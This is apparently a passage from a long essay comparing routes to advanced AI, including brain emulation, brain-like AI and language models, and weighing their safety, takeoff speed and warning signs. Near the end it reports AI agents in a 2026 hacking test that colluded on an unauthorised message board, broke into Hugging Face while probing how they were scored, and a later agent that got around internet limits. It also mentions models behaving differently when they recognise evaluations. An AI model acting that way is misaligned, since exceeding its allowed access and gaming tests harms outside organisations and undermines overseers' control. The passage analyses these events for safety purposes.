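Earlier scanning would have required a different way of tracing neurons. In 2018, researchers who traced fly neurons largely by hand needed an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, tracing the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would take 560 million person-years. FlyWire reduced the time to 19 minutes per neuron by having neural networks do most of the tracing, but a human brain would still take about 16 million person-years. So the best method of mapping brains depended on deep learning, the same field that produced language models. If learning theory had advanced more slowly, scanning would have too, unless engineers had found a substitute. One possibility is molecular barcoding, which gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can match its fragments by their labels. Researchers have only recently shown that this can work.

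Slower progress in chips would not have helped emulation arrive first either. A computer that could run one emulation at 10¹⁸ operations per second, the least demanding of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels, could also pre-train a modern language model in about four months. With enough hardware for emulation, only a lack of ideas or data could have held back designed AI. Emulation could have come first if barcoding, or something like it, had matured decades early while nobody discovered how well large networks learn. Even then, its builders would have needed a model of how neurons learn, and would have had to finish the emulation before anyone else used that model to build brain-like AI.

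## Would emulated humans have been safer than designed AI?

The safety case for emulation assumes that engineers solved scanning and modelling, and that the first machine to match an adult human was an accurate copy of one. This emulated person would remember growing up among people and would know what a promise is. If the engineers had copied someone decent, the emulated person would also want to keep their promises. Unlike Leike's competent sociopath, they would share human values as well as understand them, and nobody would have to write a reward or a specification.

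### Trust without legibility

The engineers still could not read the copy's thoughts from the simulation. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the method as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". A hundred billion simulated neurons would probably be at least as hard to interpret as a language model's parameters.

We predict what colleagues will do from their past conduct, what they tell us and how we would feel in their place. This ordinary psychology would work on an emulated human if the copy was accurate. The engineers could also choose whom to copy. A fifty-year-old candidate would have decades of behaviour to examine, along with friends and rivals who could describe it.

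Copying also allows tests that no employer could give a living person. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests staged situations, exhaustive psychological testing and direct observation of the software. Testers could offer a copy a bribe, restore its saved state to erase its memory of the offer, and then offer a larger one. Each trial would start from the same mind, so the testers could estimate the smallest bribe that person would accept. But an emulation who knew about saved states would know such tests were possible and might refuse any opportunity that looked too convenient, much as some language models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

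### Damaged copies and strange lives

All of this depends on the accuracy of the copy, and the first copies would probably be poor. Bostrom expects engineers to be able to make a crude emulation, with a distorted and only partly human mind, before they can preserve a person's beliefs and personality. Small chemical differences can have large effects. Alcohol impairs judgement without rewiring the brain, so a copy with the right connections but slightly wrong chemistry might have permanently impaired judgement.

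*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is an online discussion of a plan to emulate people before 2040. The plan came from David Dalrymple, who later led Safeguarded AI. He thought there was about a 70% chance that proteins in the membranes of neurons would be an obstacle, because they affect how a neuron responds and a map of its shape does not reveal them. He thought there was about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, would be an obstacle.

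Engineers would easily notice an error that left an emulation unable to follow a conversation, but an emulation with slightly weakened guilt or sympathy might pass every test of competence. If the only way to scan a brain was to slice it up after death, the engineers also could not compare the copy with the living original. They would have to rely on records and on the opinions of people who had known the original.

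Even a perfect copy of a person would lead a life that no human has led. At 100 times human speed, a one-hour meeting with a biological colleague would feel like four days, so a fast emulation would live either alone or among other emulations. Isolation harms ordinary people, and nobody has ever been able to make a thousand copies of themselves. Someone's good record as a doctor or judge is weak evidence of how their emulation would handle isolation or the ability to copy itself.

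Engineers could reduce the strain by running emulations at normal speed, giving them company, and restoring an earlier saved state whenever one began to change for the worse. But whoever controlled the saved states would have a great deal of power over the emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon remarks that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals from changing.

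### Owners who edit

Many owners would want to change more than an emulation's mood. The opening contributor to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, imagines an owner called "The Boss" who wants a workforce of emulations to produce more, pay closer attention to the task and cause no trouble with regulators or protesters. Engineers could make any neuron fire at will and change the number of receptors on its surface to alter what a worker found pleasant. Ideally, The Boss would employ minds that nobody regarded as persons. The contributor concludes that faithful emulations would hardly last long enough to form an economy, because owners would soon replace them with altered versions.

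The brain is badly organised for this kind of editing, and Shulman expects that most changes would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. But an owner who can copy emulations can tolerate many failures. If one edit in a thousand raised output, a company that tried 10,000 edits on separate copies would expect about ten successes, and it could copy the best of them as often as it liked. Laws could forbid this, but inspectors would have to find out what was happening inside private computers. Each successful edit would also weaken the original reason for trusting emulations, that they were still the people their friends had vouched for.

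### What Hanson derives from competition

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world economy run by emulations, or "ems". Much of this economy follows from the low cost of copying. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and the computer she runs on costs $5 an hour to rent. Anyone with the right to copy her can gain $45 an hour from each new copy, so they keep making copies. In a fully competitive market, the additional workers push wages down and bid up the price of computing until ems earn just enough to pay for the hardware they run on.

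Hanson expects employers to copy whoever produces the most for the money. Most ems would descend from a small group of very able, hard-working people and spend most of their lives at work. Many would be short-lived copies made for a single task. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of the book, describes ems crowded into a few giant cities while some biological humans live at the margins on income from investments. Hanson regards the ems as worthy successors. The reviewer doubted that the humans would keep their investment income, since minds so much cleverer than ours should be able to find a way to take it. The reviewer also noted that a few bombs could kill nearly everyone in such cities.

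Competition can make emulations less safe as a group even if nobody edits a single mind. Suppose 1% of emulations will do distasteful work without complaint, and this makes their numbers grow by 5% relative to everyone else's in each round of copying. After 100 rounds they would make up 57% of the population, and after 200 rounds more than 99%, even though most of the people chosen at the start were scrupulous. Careful selection of the first emulations therefore offers lasting protection only if someone also controls who makes copies afterwards.

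### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Their economic advantage comes from being able to delete copies. A company could save a worker's state while she was rested and interested, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold. The company could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the others.

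Most people would try to escape from such an employer, but views differ on what counts as survival. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thought like this might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a cause. If groups of emulations willing to be deleted were even modestly more productive, they could outbid everyone else for computing.

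Superorganisms could also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. People who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to attack. The same threat might not deter a superorganism, because it could replace its dead from saved copies as soon as it had captured enough hardware.

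Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that ems would coordinate and that many workers would be copies of one highly trained person, but he thinks contracts, trade and property rights would bring most of the gains without any special loyalty. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and stop when it could no longer pay for computing. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. A superorganism that kept its values shared by returning to the same saved state would lose much of this learning and innovate less. Hanson adds that among animals and human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones.

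His reply is convincing about ordinary business, where a company of varied specialists should usually beat a company of clones. It is less convincing about the use of force, because a ruler who wants reliable police may not need them to be inventive. Shulman describes an army and bureaucracy staffed by billions of copies of one tested person, perhaps one for every other resident, with each copy replaced after a short period of work so that its loyalties could not drift. Human dictators have always needed soldiers who could refuse an order. The first person copied, or whoever controlled the copies, might permanently escape that limit.

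Shulman points out that the same loyalty could enforce a liberal constitution. Two hostile countries could also use it to police a treaty. Each would send trusted copies to joint inspection teams. The copies would be limited to short, public messages and regularly reset to a saved version, so neither side could use them as spies. He therefore advises selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, though a government's rivals might fear exactly this kind of selection.

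### Why earlier emulation might be safer

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger probably depends on the order of the research that comes before emulation. Emulation requires fast computers, brain scans and models of how neurons work. Whichever of these arrives last determines what the world is like when the first emulation is made.

If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, the first emulations will be slow and few, and their influence will grow only as fast as computers improve. If understanding neurons takes decades longer, computers will have improved enough for a large population to start at once. A budget that pays for 10 emulations today would pay for about 10,000 in twenty years if the cost of computing halved every two years. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would generally be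 safer sooner than later.

They are less confident of their second conclusion, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The first generation of emulations would then be larger and more varied, which would make it harder for one person or government to seize the kind of power that Shulman describes. Laboratories might already hold scans of thousands of people when the model of neurons was finished, and could start emulating them all within a short time. If scanning came last instead, the first person scanned might be the only one emulated for months and could fill the available computers with copies.

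Safety also depends heavily on computer security, because an emulation can run on stolen hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. Hanson's answer to Shulman also depends on security, because his contracts can't protect an em whom someone can illegally copy and enslave.

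Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness therefore depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, wide access to the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make matters worse. They find some reasons to expect that good security is possible, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software. But open publication would also help anyone who wanted to use the same research to build brain-like AI.

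### Two transitions instead of one

People would still have to deal with designed AI after emulation. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state" because, if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can do so faster. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the order of arrival therefore affects the total risk. If emulation comes first, people have to survive its arrival and then that of designed AI, whereas designed AI that arrives first and goes well can help manage any later arrival of emulations.

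Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if designed AI comes first, *e* the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *b* the chance that designed AI later causes one in a world that already has emulations. If emulations come first, the total risk is *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*. That order is safer only if this total is less than *a*. The table assumes that emulations would halve the danger from designed AI, so *b* = *a*/2.

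| Risk if designed AI comes first | Total with emulation first, if its arrival carries a 10% risk | Emulation first is safer if its arrival carries less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 33% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 5.3% |

Someone who thinks designed AI has a 50% chance of going badly should therefore accept even a fairly dangerous emulation project, while someone who puts that risk at 10% should accept one only if it is quite safe. Bostrom similarly thought that emulations would probably reduce the later risk from designed AI, but that their effect on the total risk was very unclear. He concluded that the emulation-first path should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about our ability to handle designed AI ourselves.

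These figures also assume that an attempt at emulation succeeds. If the attempt has only a 50% chance of success, and failure produces brain-like AI with a 30% risk of catastrophe, the risk in the middle row rises from 19% to 24.5%, which is worse than leaving the order unchanged.

Supporters of the idea have several reasons to think emulations would halve the danger. Emulated safety researchers could work faster and in greater numbers, and they could check an AI's decisions far more often than biological people could. Emulations would also supply much of the labour that companies want from AI, which might reduce demand for designed AI. Finally, they would have a personal interest in policing large computers, because criminals could hold stolen copies of them there, and the same policing would make it harder to train a dangerous AI in secret.

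Salamon adds that fast emulations could give a country with a small lead much more time to work on safety. If the country had a four-year lead and its emulated researchers thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years for that work. Computers would seem to improve very slowly to them, so they could keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

This advantage requires fast hardware, which Eckersley and Sandberg consider dangerous because a project with that much thinking time could also use it to take over. The necessary speed may also be hard to reach. A detailed model of the brain might update every tenth of a millisecond. At a thousand times human speed, each update would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross one of today's large computing clusters before the next update.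 Research that needs physical experiments would speed up less. A richer, faster economy would also put more money and talent into all research, including careless work on AI.

The two risks are also connected, which the simple formula does not capture. If an emulation transition avoided disaster by putting one obedient lineage in charge, that lineage would decide how to build designed AI. If editing or selection had narrowed its values, *b* might be higher than *a*, and emulation first would then be worse whatever the value of *e*.

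### The cost to the emulations

The probabilities also leave out what would happen to the emulated people. Nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious. If they were, early, faulty versions might suffer. In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued against creating conscious software for this reason. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he compares creating such software to genetically engineering infants with mental disabilities so that scientists can study their development.

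The harm could begin well before anyone emulated a human, because engineers would emulate animals first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, which says roughly that researchers should assume an emulated mouse can feel what a real one can, and treat it accordingly.

Safety work could cause much of the suffering. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thoughts resemble dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack people. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again.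 They make her afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, and averse to reflecting on her values. By the time the company sells her without restrictions, her copies have been through about ten billion subjective years of testing.

Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs such a process could involve, not to predict what would happen to a typical emulation. Emma is also an unusually hard case because she is a blend of thousands of brains and does not inherit one decent person's character. A faithful copy of a well-chosen volunteer should need less correction, and the volunteer could give informed consent to some tests before the scan. But that consent may not make it acceptable to test a copy who later changes their mind.

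Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved these problems. A company that took these problems seriously would have to give up many of the methods that make emulations unusually easy to test, such as staging temptations, erasing memories and making copies to be discarded afterwards. It would then know little more about the character of its emulated staff than employers know about ordinary people, although the emulations could gain far more power.

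## How would the speed of takeoff and the warning signs have differed?

People would have time to learn which emulations to trust if the emulations multiplied over twenty years, but not if they multiplied within a month. The speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, matters in the same way for any other advanced AI. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarized by AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the modern rate, so even a slow takeoff by his definition would feel very fast to people living through it.

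How long takeoff lasts depends largely on whether ability comes from one insight or many small improvements, how much computing power each copy needs to run, and how much suitable hardware people have already installed.

### Content against architecture

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mainly on a mind's architecture, or basic design. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans built cities, so fairly small changes in design can apparently make an enormous difference. A small team that found the right design might pull far ahead of everyone else, especially once its AI began to improve itself. Hanson thought a mind is useful mostly because of its content, the many facts, skills and tools it has collected. Content accumulates slowly and its owners can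 sell or share it, so he expected AI projects to advance along with the rest of the economy.

Christiano's argument for a continuous takeoff is more general. He expects somebody to build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. If a machine could do all of a scientist's work, a slightly worse one could do half of it, and companies would pay a great deal for that. The world would therefore have changed considerably before the better machine arrived. The argument fails if the slightly worse machine is worthless, like an aeroplane that can't quite leave the ground. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over this case at length in 2021, and Yudkowsky also responded to Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" during the debate.

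The history of language models supports both sides in part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimate that better algorithms have made models roughly 22,000 times more efficient. MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of the innovations the team tested gave small gains, which together came to less than tenfold. Most of the total came from a few changes whose benefit grows with computing power.

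Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, identifies two such changes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026): the switch from an older kind of network to the Transformer, and a correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Suppose the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as the older network in a small training run and 100 times as efficient in a large one. A laboratory that just builds bigger Transformers will appear to have found another tenfold improvement, although its algorithm hasn't changed.

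Byrnes also tries to explain why the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 now. His rough guess is that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms 5 times better, engineering 2.5 times better and training data 8 times better. He admits that he has never trained a language model and didn't check these figures closely. The figures do fit the general finding that language models improved gradually because companies had to build data centres and collect better data. Christiano was right about the pace, though the steps were more often construction and purchasing than discoveries about intelligence.

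A gradual takeoff can still be short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which computing power is central. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

It could be shorter still if AI systems did the research themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that improvements of the kind Gundlach and colleagues found could support the case for or against an explosion driven by software alone, depending on other assumptions. AI systems that could think of new algorithms very quickly might still have to wait for large computers to test them on.

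### How many copies could run at once

A hardware overhang is installed computing power that a new method could use at once. To see how much it matters, imagine the world has 10 million chips, each about as fast as a high-end gaming card, and somebody perfects an AI that thinks at human speed. Each copy works around the clock, and a person-year is 2,000 hours.

| What one copy needs | Copies on 10 million chips | Work done each day |
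|---|---|---|
| A data centre with 100,000 chips | 100 | About 1 person-year |
| A server with 8 chips | 1.25 million | 15,000 person-years |
| One gaming card | 10 million | 120,000 person-years |

With 100 copies, human researchers would still do nearly all the world's research and would have time to study the new system. To run 1.25 million copies, its owners would need 12,500 times as much effective computing power. Byrnes accepts an estimate that the computing power needed to run a language model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. If that continued and the number of chips doubled every year, effective computing power would grow sixfold a year, and the owners would need a little over five years to reach 1.25 million copies. In the gaming-card case, all the copies could start running as soon as the owners got access to the chips.

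Estimates of the computing power a human-level mind needs cover nearly this whole range. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Joe Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that such a mind needs more than 10²¹ operations per second, which is as much as all 10 million chips in the example could supply. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one 2023 gaming graphics card, which performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, is enough.

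He starts from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through the brain's synapses each second and allows about one operation for each. He then expects to need far fewer operations, because engineers who understood the brain's method could carry it out directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He estimates that a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

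A reader of a later post by Byrnes argued that moving data limits brain-like programs more than arithmetic does. The reader also passed on a chatbot's estimate, which they hadn't checked, that running one brain would take 5,000 modern chips. If that were right, the stock of chips in the example would run 2,000 copies instead of 10 million. Nobody can settle the matter until someone builds such a system.

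Brain emulation can't use Byrnes's shortcut, because it has to reproduce a particular brain accurately. Byrnes mentions a programmer who tried to emulate a 1990 games console perfectly and struggled to reach full speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster. Less accurate emulators had run well on much slower computers years before. Emulating a person would require something closer to the perfect version. If each person needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels, the 10 million chips would run 1,000 people. At the middle level, all the chips together would run one person at a tenth of normal speed.

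Emulations could still multiply quickly from a small start. Hanson estimated in *The Age of Em* that their economy might double every month or so, since emulated workers could staff factories that made more computers, which could run more emulations. If their numbers also doubled monthly, 1,000 emulations would become a billion in 20 months. That growth would require factories, mines and power stations, so outsiders could see it and governments could interrupt it. If the first working emulation came after decades of further chip production, growth would depend much less on new factories.

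Some people think it would be safer to invent AGI sooner, while fewer chips are available to run it, but Byrnes thinks it is already too late for that to help. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That was enough, by his estimate, to run 4,000 brain-like AIs, but less than half of what one emulated person would need.

For game-trained agents, most of the overhang would come from the training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations over 100 days requires machines that perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the finished agent needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, those machines could run about 12,000 copies at once the next day. The same is true of language models. An emulation has no such training run, because the person whose brain was copied had already done the learning.

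A symbolic system could have grown very slowly and then very fast, if Lenat was right that enough knowledge would let it learn by reading. Cyc's 30 million assertions took about 2,000 person-years to build up. A program that learned one assertion a second would learn that many in about a year, and a hundred copies that shared what they read would need three and a half days. But Lenat's earlier programs stopped finding anything new, and Cyc never learned to read reliably, so there is much better evidence for the slow growth than for the fast growth.

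### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

The most detailed argument for a sudden takeoff concerns brain-like AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects somebody to replace them with a method that uses what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

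His evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex. He describes it as a learning algorithm that starts out random and consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence. Whether or not he is right about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. People with brains of that one design developed farming, science and rockets without anyone modifying it for each task. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, and Byrnes hopes researchers won't find out until they have a much better plan for making the resulting AI safe.

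Byrnes thinks the new method would need very little computing power, even for training. He guesses a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten modern data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in about three weeks. A single gaming card would need more than six years. Byrnes considers it possible to train on one such card within months, but that would require even less computation. In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips, which any university department could rent.

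Byrnes also expects that going from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the systems learn. A language model gets useful abilities early by imitating text, then has trouble going beyond what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as AlphaZero did in Go, and the same learning process would probably take it further. If engineers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

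Byrnes guesses that AI could go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence in zero to two years. The upper figure is the time a team of fifteen would need for thirty person-years of work, and the lower one reflects the possibility that a single training run might be enough. A takeoff this fast would not depend on the AI improving itself. In Bostrom's formula, the speed of takeoff equals the effort people and machines put into improving AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect language models to take off quickly think AI researchers will raise the effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone has the right method, so an ordinary amount of effort will be enough for a fast takeoff.

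In Byrnes's scenario, superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, probably before the developers have released the new kind of AI to anyone. Tens of thousands of groups could train one, so a government that monitored every large data centre would learn little. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless by default. He guesses the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He estimates more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance hold the view he disputes.

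### What his critics say

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting from the idea to current systems took years of work. He expects people to first build inefficient versions of any new method and run them on very large computers. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a big cluster to train a system that automated much of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

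Another commenter argued from evolution, which works through small changes that each have to be useful, or at least harmless, when they appear. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, engineers who had found five of them should therefore have something that partly works. A third commenter answered that engineers may find the parts in a different order, just as someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

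Greenblatt notes that a version of AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best in 25 hours of training. This seems to support Byrnes, though Greenblatt thinks a single training run makes progress look faster than it is. He estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A laboratory that already used nearly all the chips it could get, and quadrupled its supply every year, would need two and a half to four years to get that much more. A laboratory training on 30 chips could rent 9,000 within weeks. A game laboratory with a small, efficient method would therefore have had a faster takeoff than one that needed the world's largest computer to match people.

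One critic gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped rival. That is a narrower event than Byrnes predicts, since he allows up to two years. The same critic gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. They also treated the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, by a factor of about two to one. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50% estimate of a sudden takeoff to 33%, and a 90% estimate to 82%.

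Byrnes's best answer to Greenblatt is that early versions of the new method might work without impressing anybody. Language models can already do so much that a new kind of AI would get little attention or money until it did something they couldn't, and by then its developers might be nearly finished. This argument is reasonable for the years ahead, but it would not have applied if brain-like AI had come first, because a machine that learned like a crow or a two-year-old would have astonished everyone in a world without chatbots. Fewer chips would also have been available to run it, since much of the present stock exists to serve language models. Brain-like AI would therefore probably have given more warning if it had come first than it would now.

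### Alexander on new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander addresses a different group of sceptics, who accept that AGI needs a new method and conclude that it must be far away. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one common form, the chance of waiting at least another w years is t/(t + w). This gives a 50% chance that the wait lasts at least another t years and a 25% chance that it ends within t/3 years.

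| Last breakthrough of the same size | Years ago | Middle estimate of the wait | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | About 5 years |

These dates are not much later than many forecasts by people who expect language models to reach AGI unaided. Alexander thinks the wait could be even shorter, because the field now has far more researchers and AI is beginning to help them. But the result depends heavily on which breakthrough we choose. His list also includes written reasoning in 2024, which would give a 25% chance within eight months, and an early form of neural network from 1967, which would give the same chance within about 20 years. The arithmetic is a good reason not to assume a long delay, but we can't conclude much more from it.

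Alexander agrees with Byrnes that a new method could come soon, but he expects a much smaller break. The leading laboratories have little reason to gamble on another approach while bigger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, he thinks the laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume from where language models had left off.

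However, one of his points makes a faster takeoff more likely. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and by his account most of that time was spent scaling up. The computers now exist, so a laboratory could give a new method as much computing power as it needed almost immediately. If a small group had the idea and a large laboratory adopted it, the public would probably hear something before superintelligence arrived, but it might have months to respond instead of years.

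### The warnings that language models gave

Companies released language models while the models were still weak, and millions of people used them. The public saw the models invent facts, flatter users and follow harmful instructions long before they could do most skilled work. The most serious warning so far came in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in that test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages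 and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Game-playing systems that pursue their score had long posed the same problem, but here the damage was outside the game.

At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, going back to April, in which its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The warnings were therefore public and hard to dismiss, but some came late. OpenAI discovered who was behind the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

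Both companies slowed down for a time. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its authorised limits.

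Governments and executives also responded. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress and committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. Public warnings changed what companies did, but the first pauses lasted only weeks and nearly all the measures were voluntary.

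### What the other routes would have shown

A laboratory that trained agents in games would have seen many faults, and seen them earlier. OpenAI published examples of a boat that drove in circles and agents that rode on boxes, both warnings that agents can earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. But these faults harmed nobody, and the videos of them were entertaining. An agent that broke out of its simulator might have crashed only a few of the laboratory's own computers, leaving no outside victim to report it. People could learn how skilled OpenAI Five was by playing against it, but not how a similar agent would behave with a bank account. The first alarming incident would probably have come after the laboratory gave a highly capable agent real work.

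The nearest equivalent in a logic project happened when a EURISKO rule took credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat described the case in print, but outsiders could not run his programs. A larger project under a ministry or a defence agency might have published even less. Its builders would still have had one useful measure, the share of sentences that the system could turn into correct rules unaided. If that share had risen from half to nine tenths, they would have known that rapid learning was close. Inspectors could also have read the new rules.

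A brain-scanning project would have been the hardest to hide, because it needs rooms full of microscopes, many specialists and a long series of animals. The cost of mapping a neuron would have been public for years, and once an emulation of a mouse worked, people would have known roughly what was coming. The first emulated people could also have told others how they were being treated, unless their owners prevented it. False alarms would have been a problem, since Eon Systems was already claiming to have uploaded a fly in 2026. Brain-like AI might also have arrived first, while people were watching for emulations.

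| Route | What would have set the pace | Likely takeoff | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Data centres and training data | Gradual so far, over years, but perhaps faster once AI does most AI research | Frequent and public from an early stage, though sometimes late |
| Game-trained agents | Building rich simulated worlds, then computing power for training | Slow to become useful, then weeks to a few years through the human range | Many harmless faults inside games, few involving people before real work began |
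| Symbolic systems | Writing rules by hand until the system could read | Decades, then possibly days if Lenat's threshold was real | Measurable progress in reading, seen mainly by the builders |
| Brain emulation | Scanning and neuron models, then the supply of computers | Months to years, and faster if many chips were already waiting | Falling scanning costs and emulated animals, visible years ahead |
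| Brain-like AI | One insight into how the brain learns, if Byrnes is right | Zero to two years for Byrnes, longer for Greenblatt | Possibly none today, probably more if it had come before language models |

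## Does every route end in goal-directed agents?

The speed of takeoff would matter less if advanced AI had no goals of its own. A system is goal-directed to the extent that goals explain and predict its behaviour as its circumstances change. If someone moves the cheese, a real mouse goes to the new place, while a clockwork mouse keeps running in the old direction. Many researchers expect every route to powerful AI to end in goal-directed systems. If they are right, a different route might only have postponed the problems such systems pose.

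People who think every route ends in goal-directed agents give four reasons. Customers want machines that get work done, training on results rewards planning, many different goals call for the same means, and anything that chooses consistently looks as if it is maximising something. Each reason depends on a different premise, and the first two have held up best.

### Customers want work done

One proposal for making AI safe is to restrict it to predictions and advice, while people approve and carry out every action. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such "tool AIs" would lose out to autonomous agents trained by reinforcement learning. He expects agents to be more valuable and more intelligent.

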